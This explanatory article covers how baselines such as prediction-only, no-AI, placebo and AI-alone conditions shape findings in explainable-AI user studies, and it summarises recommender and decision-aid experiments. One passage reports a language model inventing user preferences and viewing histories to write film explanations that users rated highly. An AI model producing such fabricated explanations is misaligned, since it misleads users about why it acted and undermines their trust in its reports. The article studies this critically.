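# Choosing the baseline when evaluating explainable AI

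## What explanations are compared with, and what each comparison measures

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 65 user studies, uses the term for systems that give users understandable explanations of single predictions or of how the whole model works. It separates the core system, which does the task, from the explanation that comes with it. For example, a core system might estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and the explanation might list the facts about the borrower that raised the estimate.

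Explanations are hard to evaluate because people usually receive them together with the AI's estimate. Suppose loan officers make better decisions once they have a program's estimates and its notes explaining them. The notes may have helped, or the estimates alone may account for the improvement. To find out, an evaluator has to compare the officers' results with something else, called the baseline. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) define separate scores for five uses of explanations, including teaching people and helping them decide when to rely on an AI, and hold that each score is meaningful only when compared with the alternatives.

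### Kinds of explanation

For images, a common explanation is a saliency map or heatmap, an overlay marking the pixels said to have mattered for the model's answer. For text and tables, the equivalent is a set of words or features with importance scores. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, produce such scores for almost any model by varying the input and recording how the output changes.

Other explanations point to cases instead of features. Similar examples are earlier cases, usually from the training data, that are close to the present one by some distance measure. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. For example, the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned $1,000 more. Rules take the form "if these conditions hold, the model gives this answer". Text explanations give the reasons in ordinary sentences, and a language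 model now often writes them.

Confidence scores can be classed as explanations or as part of the prediction. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counts them as explanations because they help a user decide whether to rely on a prediction, although they give no reason for it. Many experimenters treat them as part of the prediction and show them to the control group too. This makes the test harder for the explanation, which must then add to the help users already get from the score.

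### The comparison conditions

The simplest baseline is the unaided human, who does the task with no AI help. In the prediction-only condition, people see the AI's answer, with or without its confidence score, but no explanation. Many papers call this condition "no explanation" or just "the control". The name "the control" can mislead, because other experimenters use it for people who have no AI at all. Kenny and colleagues use it in both senses. Their general advice is to include a no-explanation control, but in their test of reliance on AI, the control is a condition without AI advice.

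The AI-alone baseline requires no participants, because the evaluator scores the system's own answers on the same cases. A person and an AI together must beat this score to show complementary performance, which means doing better than either does alone.

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no information about why the system answered as it did. Researchers can make one by highlighting words at random or, as *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes, by showing people the explanation that a language model wrote for a different case. Such placebos can still affect readers, because a random highlight can land on an informative word and a text about another case can contradict what the reader sees.

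A competing explanation is another real type of explanation, as when a study compares similar examples with a heatmap. The result depends a lot on the quality of the competitor. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports evaluations that asked people to choose between the researchers' own method and a plainly worse one that had grammatical errors or faulty logic.

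The remaining baseline is the ground-truth reference, an explanation that the evaluator takes to be correct, such as a doctor's outline of a tumour. Comparing an explanation with this reference measures how closely the two match, not how well anyone performs the task.

### Splitting one result into its parts

When an experimenter gives people an AI with explanations and compares them with people who have no AI, the difference contains two effects. Writing each condition's name for its average score:

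(explained AI − unaided human) = (explained AI − prediction-only) + (prediction-only − unaided human)

The two sides are equal because the prediction-only score appears once with each sign and cancels. The first bracket on the right is the effect of adding the explanation, and the second is the effect of the advice. A study without a prediction-only group can measure only their sum.

The accuracies in the following table are invented for an imaginary experiment in which people using an AI with explanations answer 73% of the cases correctly.

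| Baseline | What the participant has | Invented accuracy | Explained AI (73%) minus the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided human | The case | 60% | +13 points |
| Prediction-only | The case and the AI's answer | 72% | +1 point |
| Placebic explanation | The case, the AI's answer and an empty explanation | 73% | 0 points |
| AI alone | No participant | 80% | −7 points |

The same 73% is a gain of 13 points, a gain of 1, no gain, or a loss of 7, depending on the baseline. Of the 13 points, 12 come from the prediction and 1 from the explanation. The placebo comparison splits that 1 point into the effect of having something that looks like an explanation (73 − 72 = 1) and the effect of its content (73 − 73 = 0). A paper on a new explanation method that reported only the 13-point gain would credit the method with 12 points that came from the prediction.

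The AI-alone figure is not part of this sum. A participant who copied the AI's answer every time would score 80%, so at 73% people must sometimes have overruled it when it was right. Whether this counts against the explanation depends on its purpose. If the law or good practice requires a person to make the final decision, the designer can use the comparison with prediction-only to decide whether to show the explanation. If the question is whether to involve a person at all, the 7-point gap is the relevant result, at least for accuracy. An explanation could close that gap by persuading everyone to accept every answer, but the team would then match the AI without adding anything to it.

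The baselines also differ in how much data they require. With the usual statistical settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference), an experimenter needs about 200 independent answers per group to detect the rise from 60% to 73%, and about 31,000 per group to detect the rise from 72% to 73%. Few user studies collect nearly that many, so a finding of "no significant difference" from prediction-only often leaves open whether the explanation has a small effect or none.

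The decomposition can be applied to the reliance test of Kenny and colleagues, which has three conditions: no AI advice, advice with a saliency explanation, and advice with two similar examples. On one task, classifying people in census data, similar examples ranked first, no AI second and saliency last in the human results that serve as the reference. Comparing examples with saliency isolates the difference between explanations, because both groups have the AI's advice. The no-AI group's second place is harder to interpret. Saliency may have done harm, or the advice itself may have misled people regardless of the explanation, and these three conditions cannot separate the two.

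Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the "behavioral value" of an explanation as the expected score of people who have it minus the expected score of people who do not, where both groups see the case and the prediction. This is the first bracket of the decomposition. In their reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the behavioral value was 10 percentage points of accuracy for heatmaps and 7 for random heatmaps.

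Guo and colleagues add a comparison that an evaluator can make before recruiting anyone. It uses an ideal reasoner who sees all the model's inputs and knows exactly how they relate to the truth. This reasoner gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is derived from the input and the prediction and contains no information beyond them. Any benefit to real people must therefore come from helping them use information they already had. The largest possible gain is the difference between the ideal reasoner's score with the inputs and the score from giving the best single answer in every case. For a simulated biopsy decision using hospital records and chest X-rays, they put that difference at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the single answer's score. Where the difference is close to zero, no explanation could have helped much, and finding no improvement over showing the prediction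 alone reflects the task more than the explanation.

Accuracy is the easiest outcome to compare, but the same subtraction applies to speed and decision quality. Some outcomes, however, lack one of the baselines. People cannot report trust in a system they have not seen, so a study of trust has no unaided-human condition, and its lowest baseline is prediction-only.

### What researchers compare in practice

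The usual baseline is prediction-only, called "no explanation". Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, drew on 226 papers and found that most of the study designs compared an explanation with a condition without one, typically the same interface with the explanation features removed. They warn that the choice of baseline can affect both the significance of a result and what it implies. Among the exceptions they record, one group of experimenters added a condition with no AI. Another varied only the length and complexity of the explanations and had no condition without them, a design that can show that long explanations slow people down but not whether people needed any. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan also report a proposal to replace the no-explanation condition with placebic explanations, since people may respond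 well to the mere presence of a reason. In the invented example, an experimenter who did this would not have the 72% and so could not tell that the empty explanation added a point.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 user studies and gives a checklist for experimenters. Under "control group", it recommends a baseline without explanations and, for studies that compare types of explanation, a further baseline such as random explanations. The paper's reason is that one type will always come out best in such a comparison, even if none of them helps. Suppose people given three types of explanation reached accuracies of 68%, 70% and 73%, while people given only the prediction reached 72%. The best type would add one percentage point and the other two would lower accuracy, but a study of the three types alone would show only how they rank.

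In Rong and colleagues' results, explanations often fail to show a benefit over a control, which suggests why experimenters might prefer to compare explanations with each other. On trust, about half of the studies found a positive effect and the other half could not confirm one. This tally combines comparisons with random explanations and comparisons with no explanation, so it does not show whether a positive result means that an explanation did better than a random one or better than a prediction alone. Later meta-analyses, which pool effect sizes, have the same problem.

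Research on counterfactuals has the opposite gap. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods for generating them. Papers on 25 of the methods reported a user test of the method itself (the abstract gives 21%), and these tests typically showed some improvement over a no-explanation control. Only 7 of the 100 were compared with another method in a user test. Computational comparisons were more common, at 40 of 100, but some of these compared a method only with variants of itself. The measures used, such as how few features a counterfactual changes, rested mostly on the researchers' intuition about what people find helpful.

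This literature gives designers some support in deciding whether to show counterfactuals at all, but almost none in choosing one of the hundred algorithms, because doing better than no explanation does not distinguish a good counterfactual from a mediocre one. The two surveys do not conflict, because they address different claims. Rong and colleagues are concerned with the claim that explanations help, which requires a comparison with a condition without them. Keane and colleagues are concerned with the claim that one method improves on the last, which requires a comparison with a competing method.

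Most papers on explainable AI do not run either comparison with human participants. Suh and colleagues searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable" or "interpretable" AI. Of these, 253 also had terms pointing to a human evaluation, such as "user test" or "human experiment". They read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested something with people.

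The true share is probably higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed any paper that described its user study in the body but used other words in the abstract. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five had an evaluation with users. They reply that even if their search had missed nine studies out of ten, the share would only reach 7%. The gap between 7% and 20% may arise because the Scopus search covered a far broader literature than a few selective conferences. On any of these figures, a large majority of explanation methods have no human baseline of any kind.

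### Scoring an explanation against a correct answer

Much of the remaining evaluation compares explanations with a ground-truth reference. For image heatmaps, the reference is usually a region that a person has outlined, and two measures are common. Overlap, or intersection over union, is the area shared by the explanation and the reference, divided by the total area they cover together. Two regions of 100 pixels each that share 50 pixels score 50/150, or 0.33. The pointing game score is the share of images in which the heatmap's most highly rated point falls inside the outline. The two scores can differ sharply. A heatmap that marks 5 pixels, all inside an outline of 100, counts as a hit in the pointing game but has an overlap of only 0.05.

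What a high score means depends on where the reference came from. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and plausibility is how well it matches what people think is the right reason. Comparing an explanation with an outline drawn by a person measures plausibility. If a model recognises ships by the water around them, a heatmap that marks the water is faithful but scores zero against an outline of the ship. A heatmap that marks the hull scores well even though it misleads the reader. Mohseni and colleagues cite work that found a similar mismatch in models that answer questions about pictures, where the models gave weight to different regions from the ones people looked at.

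To test faithfulness, the evaluator needs a reference that comes from the model. One approach in the same survey uses models simple enough to read, such as small decision trees, and checks whether an explanation method recovers the features they use. This only works for models that need little explanation. In another approach, researchers plant a decision rule in the data or the model, so they know in advance which features matter.

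Rong and colleagues argue that experimenters running user studies should check whether explanations are faithful before showing them to anyone, and report that most do not. If the explanations in the main condition are unfaithful, the study may measure only a placebo effect, even though no condition is labeled a placebo. Evaluation by people alone can also reward explanations for being persuasive.

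The word "baseline" also has a second, technical meaning. Some attribution methods, which divide a model's output among the features of its input, compare the actual input with a reference input, often an all-black image or a row of zeros. Many papers call that reference input the baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) is about how these baselines affect explainability metrics. Changing the reference input can change an explanation even when the model stays the same. This kind of baseline is part of the attribution calculation, not a condition in an experiment. A single study may have both kinds, such as a black image in its attribution method and a group of people who see only the prediction.

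## Film and book recommendations: persuading users or informing them

A recommender system predicts how much a person will like each item and suggests the items with the highest predictions. Many use collaborative filtering, which finds "neighbours", people whose past ratings resemble the user's, and uses their ratings of an item to predict the user's own. Two early experiments on explaining these predictions used different baselines. A chart of the neighbours' ratings did best in the first experiment, and a very similar chart did worst in the second.

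### Twenty-one displays for a film recommendation

In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) ran an experiment with 78 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation website at the University of Minnesota. They asked each user to imagine having seven dollars and a free evening, and wanting to go to the cinema only if a film was worth seeing. Each user then saw 21 recommendations, each with a different explanation display, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to see the film. The researchers hid the titles so that a film's reputation would not affect the answers.

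Two of the displays were base cases with no supporting data, which makes them a prediction-only condition.

| Rank | Display | Mean answer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Histogram of neighbours' ratings, grouped into good, neutral and bad | 5.25 |
| 2 | How often MovieLens had predicted correctly for this user | 5.19 |
| 3 | Histogram of neighbours' ratings, ungrouped | 5.09 |
| 11 and 12 | No supporting data (two wordings) | 4.53 and 4.51 |
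| 20 | Number of neighbours and their average correlation with the user | 4.08 |
| 21 | Average rating from all users | 3.94 |

Ten displays ranked above the no-data base cases and nine below, although the best of those nine, a statement of the system's confidence, had the same rounded mean as the base cases, 4.51. The lower nine also included a complex graph of the neighbours' ratings and similarity (4.36) and a note that critics recommended the film (4.21). With about 76 answers per display and a typical spread of 1.3 points, two means have to differ by roughly 0.4 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The histograms scored above the base cases by more than that, and the overall average display scored below them by more than that, but most displays in the middle of the list are indistinguishable from no data. The complex graph, for example, beat the overall average display by 0.42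 points, yet users were no keener to see the film with the graph than with no data.

All of these scores measure persuasion, because a higher score counts as a better result whether or not the user would have enjoyed the film. Herlocker and colleagues also studied the quality of decisions. In a field study, they asked 210 MovieLens users, some with explanation displays and some without, to report on films they later saw. They found no clear improvement in how well people chose, but noted that they could not control many of the influences on those choices.

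### The reader's later judgement as the reference

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion*, objected to using explanations to make people want the recommended item. They argued that a good explanation lets users estimate accurately how much they will like the item, even if they then turn it down. They therefore replaced the unexplained recommendation as the baseline with a ground truth from the users themselves.

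Their system, LIBRA, recommended books using both the neighbours' ratings and the words in book descriptions. They tested three styles of explanation:

- The keyword style listed the words in the book's description that had contributed most to the recommendation, each with a strength.
- The neighbour style showed a histogram of the neighbours' ratings, grouped into good, neutral and bad, modelled on the MovieLens winner.
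- The influence style listed books the user had already rated and how much each of those ratings had raised or lowered the recommendation.

Each participant first rated some books so that LIBRA could recommend one. LIBRA then showed the recommended book without its title or author, once with each style of explanation in random order, and the participant rated it from 1 to 5 each time. Finally, the participant read the book's pages on Amazon and rated it again. The score for each style was the rating given from the explanation minus this later rating, so a positive score means that the participant had overrated the book.

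Thirty-four people took part, mostly students at the University of Texas at Austin. Some repeated the procedure, so there were 53 recommendations in all. The mean rating after reading the Amazon pages was 3.75.

| Style | Mean rating from the explanation | Mean gap | 95% confidence interval for the gap | Correlation with the later rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 3.75 | 0.00 | −0.32 to 0.32 | 0.34 |
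| Influence | 3.75 | 0.00 | −0.36 to 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Neighbour | 4.49 | +0.74 | 0.40 to 1.07 | −0.02 |

In t-tests, only the neighbour style's gap differed significantly from zero. Only the keyword style's ratings had a statistically significant correlation with the later ratings (p = 0.01).

Much of the neighbour style's gap is probably due to how the recommender selects books. LIBRA explained only books that it recommended, and it tended to recommend a book because the neighbours liked it. Almost every histogram therefore has a tall "good" bar, however much the reader will like the book. This fits the spread of the ratings, which had a standard deviation of 0.64 for the neighbour style and about 1 for the other two. Readers who saw the histogram gave nearly every book a high rating. Keywords and past ratings vary more from book to book, and a reader can disagree with them. For example,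 a reader who sees that a book was recommended because of the word "dragons" may know at once that the recommendation is a mistake.

The mean gaps of zero for the other two styles don't show that individual ratings were accurate, because overrating one book cancels underrating another. The individual gaps had a standard deviation of 1.14 points for keywords and 1.30 for influence. A reader who ignored the explanation and answered 3.75, the average later rating, every time would also have had a mean gap of zero, with a standard deviation of only 1.02. The correlations are better evidence that a style carried information about the particular book, but even the keyword style's correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the later ratings.

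### How the baseline changes the ranking

*Knowledge-aware Autoencoders for Explainable Recommender Sytems* (2018) has a formula for each aim, in which the averages run over users and items:

persuasiveness = average of (rating with the explanation − rating before it)

effectiveness = average of |rating with the explanation − later rating|

A high value is good for persuasiveness and a low one for effectiveness. Taking the absolute value stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling.

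In this invented example, a system recommends two books to a reader who will eventually rate one 3 and the other 5. Knowing only that the system recommends them, the reader expects to rate both 4.

| What the reader sees | Expected rating of the book later rated 3 | Expected rating of the book later rated 5 | Persuasiveness | Effectiveness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 0 (the baseline) | 1 |
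| Neighbour histogram | 4.5 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Keywords | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with the recommendation without an explanation, the histogram has the larger effect, raising each expectation by half a point. The keywords lower one expectation by a point and raise the other by a point, so on average they appear to have no effect. Compared with the later ratings, the keywords do better because they produce expectations that match those ratings exactly. The histogram is no better than having no explanation, because it increases the error on the weaker book and reduces the error on the stronger book by the same amount.

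Persuading users and informing them conflict only when the system recommends weaker books. If users went on to love every book it recommended, raising their expectations would also make those expectations more accurate. A shop with a very good recommender could therefore defend a persuasive display on grounds of accuracy, but it would need users' later ratings as evidence.

### What the early experiments leave open

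Both samples were small, and several of the 53 book recommendations came from the same people, so they are weaker evidence than 53 independent results would be. The experiments also differed in more than their baselines. In one, users rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to go and see a film, and in the other they rated a book on a five-point scale. The reversal in the histogram's results is suggestive, but the two results came from different groups of users.

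Bilgic and Mooney also did not include a condition without an explanation, so the gap of 0.74 is hard to attribute. If readers who knew only that LIBRA recommended a book would have rated it 4.5 anyway, the recommendation caused the overrating and the histogram failed to correct it. If they would have rated it 3.75, the histogram caused all of the overrating.

The later rating also has a weakness, because the participants did not read the books. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (Balog, Radlinski and Petrov, 2023) describes this step as approximating consumption, with people given a description or reviews instead of the item. An Amazon page is partly sales material, so the later ratings may also have been too high.

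Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, studied music to get closer to real consumption, because trying an unfamiliar artist takes minutes. They showed 237 people artists they did not know, with explanations such as the name of a friend who liked the artist, and asked how likely they were to check the artist out. After at least three days, 175 of them came back, listened to the top three songs by some of the artists and rated them. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average likelihood was 2.71 when the explanation gave a close friend's name and the number of friends who liked the artist, and 2.08 when it named a random friend. The ratings after listening did not show the same advantage, and the likelihood of trying an artist had little correlation with liking the music. This may be partly because a person can be unlikely to look up an artist and still enjoy the songs. The study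 also lacked a condition without explanations.

Balog and colleagues included a baseline without explanations and judged people's choices against a recommender's ranking. Each of their 129 participants chose between three films they had not seen, which the recommender had ranked using their ratings of other films. Some choices came with no explanations, and some with neutral ones that mentioned two good and two bad points for every film. In the rest, one randomly selected film had an explanation that leaned towards praise or criticism. The slanted explanations changed people's choices, sometimes in favour of a film that the recommender had ranked lower. This design measures harm without requiring participants to watch the films, but it assumes that the recommender's ranking matches each person's taste.

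### What recent studies measure

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure persuasion, or ask users whether they feel informed. The word "effectiveness" can obscure this. *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024) distinguishes perceived effectiveness, which users report themselves, from the measured difference between an item's estimated and actual quality. According to the survey *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025), most studies evaluate users' perceptions, with statements such as "This explanation helps me determine how well I will like this movie". Someone who saw Bilgic and Mooney's histograms might well have agreed with a similar statement about a book and still overrated it.

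In *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025), 129 participants rated purely positive explanations of popular films higher than explanations that included drawbacks, for effectiveness as well as for trust and satisfaction. The paper cautions that familiarity with the films may have affected the answers. Even if it didn't, the ratings show which explanations people liked, but not whether omitting the drawbacks helped anyone predict their own enjoyment.

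In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) gave each of 326 participants three film recommendations with a synopsis. Three of the four groups also read an explanation written by a language model. Opinions of the films did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.643), yet participants with explanations tended to agree that the explanation made them more likely to watch the film. To judge this, they had to guess how they would have felt without the explanation. The researchers could have measured that baseline in the group without explanations by asking all participants how likely they were to watch. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) also has a no-explanation condition and asks about the intention to watch, but it too measures effectiveness by user ratings.

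People can rate an explanation highly even when it is false. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, asked 216 people to rate film explanations on six qualities, including persuasiveness and transparency. The highest mean rating, 3.63 out of 5, went to explanations from a language model that had no information about the user's tastes or why the system had chosen the film. Without this information, the model made up preferences or a viewing history. The lowest, 3.12, went to one-sentence explanations that the model based on the recommender's actual reasoning. Longer explanations tended to get higher ratings, so length may account for some of the difference.

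Other researchers have measured behaviour, which is better evidence of persuasion than questionnaire answers. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) explicitly aim to persuade. They had 529 people choose an instant coffee or a hotel from four options that matched their preferences. The baseline explanation mentioned only those preferences. Adding a plain statement about sustainability left choices essentially unchanged, but people rated the explanations more favourably, so a study that relied on questionnaires would have counted the statement as a success. The share of sustainable choices rose to 69% when the explanation framed the same fact more persuasively, and to 67% when it mentioned that most other customers chose such products.

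In the largest test, described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with a no-explanation control for five weeks among tens of millions of Netflix members using the mobile app. Viewing of titles that were new to the member rose by a relative 0.2%, and sessions in which the member found something to play rose by 0.3%. Kong and colleagues conclude that the explanations are useful as well as compliant with their quality standards. The control group supports the claim that explanations led people to actually start more titles. But they report no ratings from after viewing, so the extra plays could be of films that members were glad to discover or films that sounded better than they were.

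## Advice with explanations, advice without them, and no advice

A film has no correct rating, so the recommendation studies had to compare people's expectations with their own later opinions. Other tasks have a correct answer, such as deciding whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, so an experimenter can score people, an AI, and people using the AI on the same reviews. Much of the early evidence that explanations improve decisions came from experiments of this kind. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) revisited eight of them and compared the AI's own score with the people's.

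### Gains over people working alone

Seven of the eight had complete figures. The last column below, calculated from the others, shows the team's gain over people alone as a share of the AI's lead over people alone.

| Task | People alone | People with the AI | AI alone | Share of the lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% | 65% |
| Fake hotel reviews (another experiment) | 54.6% | 74.0% | 86.3% | 61% |
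| Income category | 65% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Nutrition | 46% | 74% | 75% | 97% |
| Risk of low blood oxygen (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 80% |
| Loan defaults (score scaled from 0 to 1) | 0 | 0.682 | 1 | 68% |
| House prices (average error, lower is better) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 | 76% |

In the first row, people with the AI scored 23.5 points more than people alone and 12.4 points less than the AI alone. "Explanations help" is a fair summary only if the baseline is people alone. Even then, the AI's answers could account for the whole gain, because the table does not separate their effect from that of the explanations. A participant who copied the AI's answers on a random two-thirds of the reviews and judged the rest unaided would score about 75% without reading any explanations.

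None of the teams in the table reached complementary performance. Bansal and colleagues name Bilgic and Mooney's book experiment as a possible exception among earlier studies.

### An AI no more accurate than its users

If only accuracy matters, people are worth including when they can catch the AI's mistakes, and an explanation might help them do so. But an AI that is far more accurate than its users makes few mistakes that they would notice. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had a reasonable chance of correcting the other.

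They recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and ended up with about 100 in each condition. One group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, another did the same for 50 book reviews, and a third answered 20 logic questions like those on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Unaided people in pilot studies had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the logic questions. Everyone learned after each answer whether it was correct. For the reviews, the largest bonuses required more than 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn them by copying the AI.

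The experiment had these conditions:

- Unaided participants saw only the review or question.
- The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score.
- A one-sided explanation added the evidence for the AI's answer.
- A two-sided explanation also gave the evidence for the runner-up answer.
- An adaptive explanation was one-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when its confidence fell below a threshold.

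For the reviews, the evidence was highlighted words selected by LIME. Another group saw adaptive explanations with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand. For the law questions, the researchers wrote all the explanations. They adapted those for the correct answers from a preparation book and composed plausible arguments for the wrong ones.

Every group with the AI achieved complementary performance on every task. On beer reviews, unaided people scored 82%, the AI alone 84%, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%, and people who also saw a one-sided explanation 88%. The difference between the last two groups was not significant (p = 0.24), nor was it for book reviews (p = 0.22) or law questions (p = 0.64). Neither the adaptive explanations nor the hand-picked phrases significantly improved performance.

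The totals don't show that, on beer reviews and law questions, one-sided explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8, a gain of 1 percentage point on the first set would cancel a loss of about 5 points on the second. When the AI was wrong on book reviews, however, people with one-sided explanations did 5% better than people with only the confidence score. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who had seen such obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less.

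Several participants said they used a confidence cut-off, such as accepting the AI's prediction whenever its confidence was above 85%. The experiment had no group that saw only the prediction, so it doesn't show whether explanations would help users when a system has no usable confidence score.

Participants' opinions would have supported a more favourable conclusion about the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive explanations found the AI's assistance useful, against 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The figures were 65% against 49% for book reviews and 63% against 45% for law questions.

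### The three conditions side by side

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran the three conditions that the decomposition requires: no AI, the AI's prediction, and the prediction with an explanation. They assigned each of 300 people to one condition and one of two tasks, with 50 people in each combination. One task was to judge from census data whether a person had a high income. The other was to judge from COMPAS, a dataset on American criminal defendants, whether a defendant had reoffended within two years. The explanations were rules called anchors. An anchor lists a few facts that are enough to determine the AI's prediction, whatever the other facts are.

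On the census task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people who saw its prediction were more accurate than unaided people (p < 0.01), as were people who saw the prediction with an explanation (p < 0.001). The two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, no pair of groups differed significantly. The AI could improve accuracy less there, since it was right about 69% of the time and unaided people already scored 63.7%.

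On the census task, comparing only the unaided group with the group given explained AI advice would have shown a highly significant difference. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without the prediction-only group, crediting the explanation for the difference would have been a "reasonable but flawed inference".

Only 14 of the 200 people who had the AI's help were more accurate than the AI was on the same cases. Ten of them saw only the prediction and four saw explanations. These numbers are too small to show that explanations hindered people, but they don't suggest that explanations helped.

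Earlier studies comparing explained predictions with predictions alone had mixed results, according to the same paper. Explanations improved accuracy in an experiment on fake hotel reviews and in another on the fat content of meals. They did not help people judge loans or reoffending, and there was some evidence of harm for house prices and incomes. Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that explanations may help only where the material is very intuitive. A few words in a review or an ingredient in a photograph may mean more to a lay person than a rule about capital gains.

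### Accepting the AI's wrong answers

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. In a task with two possible answers, a person's accuracy depends on how often they accept right answers and reject wrong ones. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the cases,

accuracy = *a* × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

If an explanation is merely persuasive and raises acceptance by *r* percentage points whether the AI is right or wrong, accuracy changes by *ar* − (1 − *a*)*r*, or (2*a* − 1)*r*, where *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right. With an AI that is right 87% of the time, as in the first hotel-review experiment, 10 extra points of acceptance add 7.4 points of accuracy. An explanation with no useful content can therefore beat showing the prediction alone if the AI is usually right and people had been ignoring some of its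 advice. An instruction to follow the AI would have the same effect. Experimenters have to report results separately for the cases where the AI was wrong to tell persuasion from better judgement.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) compared AI predictions with and without explanations written by a language model, GPT-4o. The 320 participants judged incomes from census data or whether a student would pass a course. They saw the AI's prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and in some conditions the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

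People may not read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. Each participant decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, with or without an explanation, and decided again. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the incorrect option, and 87% of the people shown it missed the instruction. They had little reason to read the explanation, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. The result suggests that people skip explanations of answers they already accept, so an explanation has little chance of revealing a mistake that the person and the AI share.

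When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read a text explanation switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%).

Explanations do not always increase over-reliance. Alufaisan and colleagues found no sign that people followed the AI more often when it gave its rules. In the master's thesis *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) found that people judging news items ended up agreeing with about 61% of the AI's wrong advice, whether they saw only its prediction or highlighted words as well.

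### A task where explanations helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the AI's answer from its explanation by revealing them in stages. Twenty-seven people worked on visual puzzles with a missing panel. They answered once alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation, even though accuracy had not improved.

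Cohen and colleagues found a very different result on LSAT questions. They gave each of 80 people ten questions, chosen so that the AI answered six correctly. The AI's answer appeared either alone or with one of three additions: its probabilities for each option, an explanation written by an expert, or an explanation written by ChatGPT-5.

| What accompanied the AI's answer | Accuracy | AI's right answers accepted | AI's wrong answers corrected |
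|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prediction-only) | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points over prediction-only, to above the AI's own 60%. Persuasion alone cannot explain this, because people also corrected more of the AI's mistakes. People can check a written argument about a logic question against the question, and reading it may help them solve the problem even if its conclusion is wrong. A separate experiment found the opposite pattern on the visual puzzles, where a verbal argument is harder to check. With 20 people per condition, those given the language model's explanations corrected only 16% of its mistakes, the lowest share of any group, although the groups did not differ significantly.

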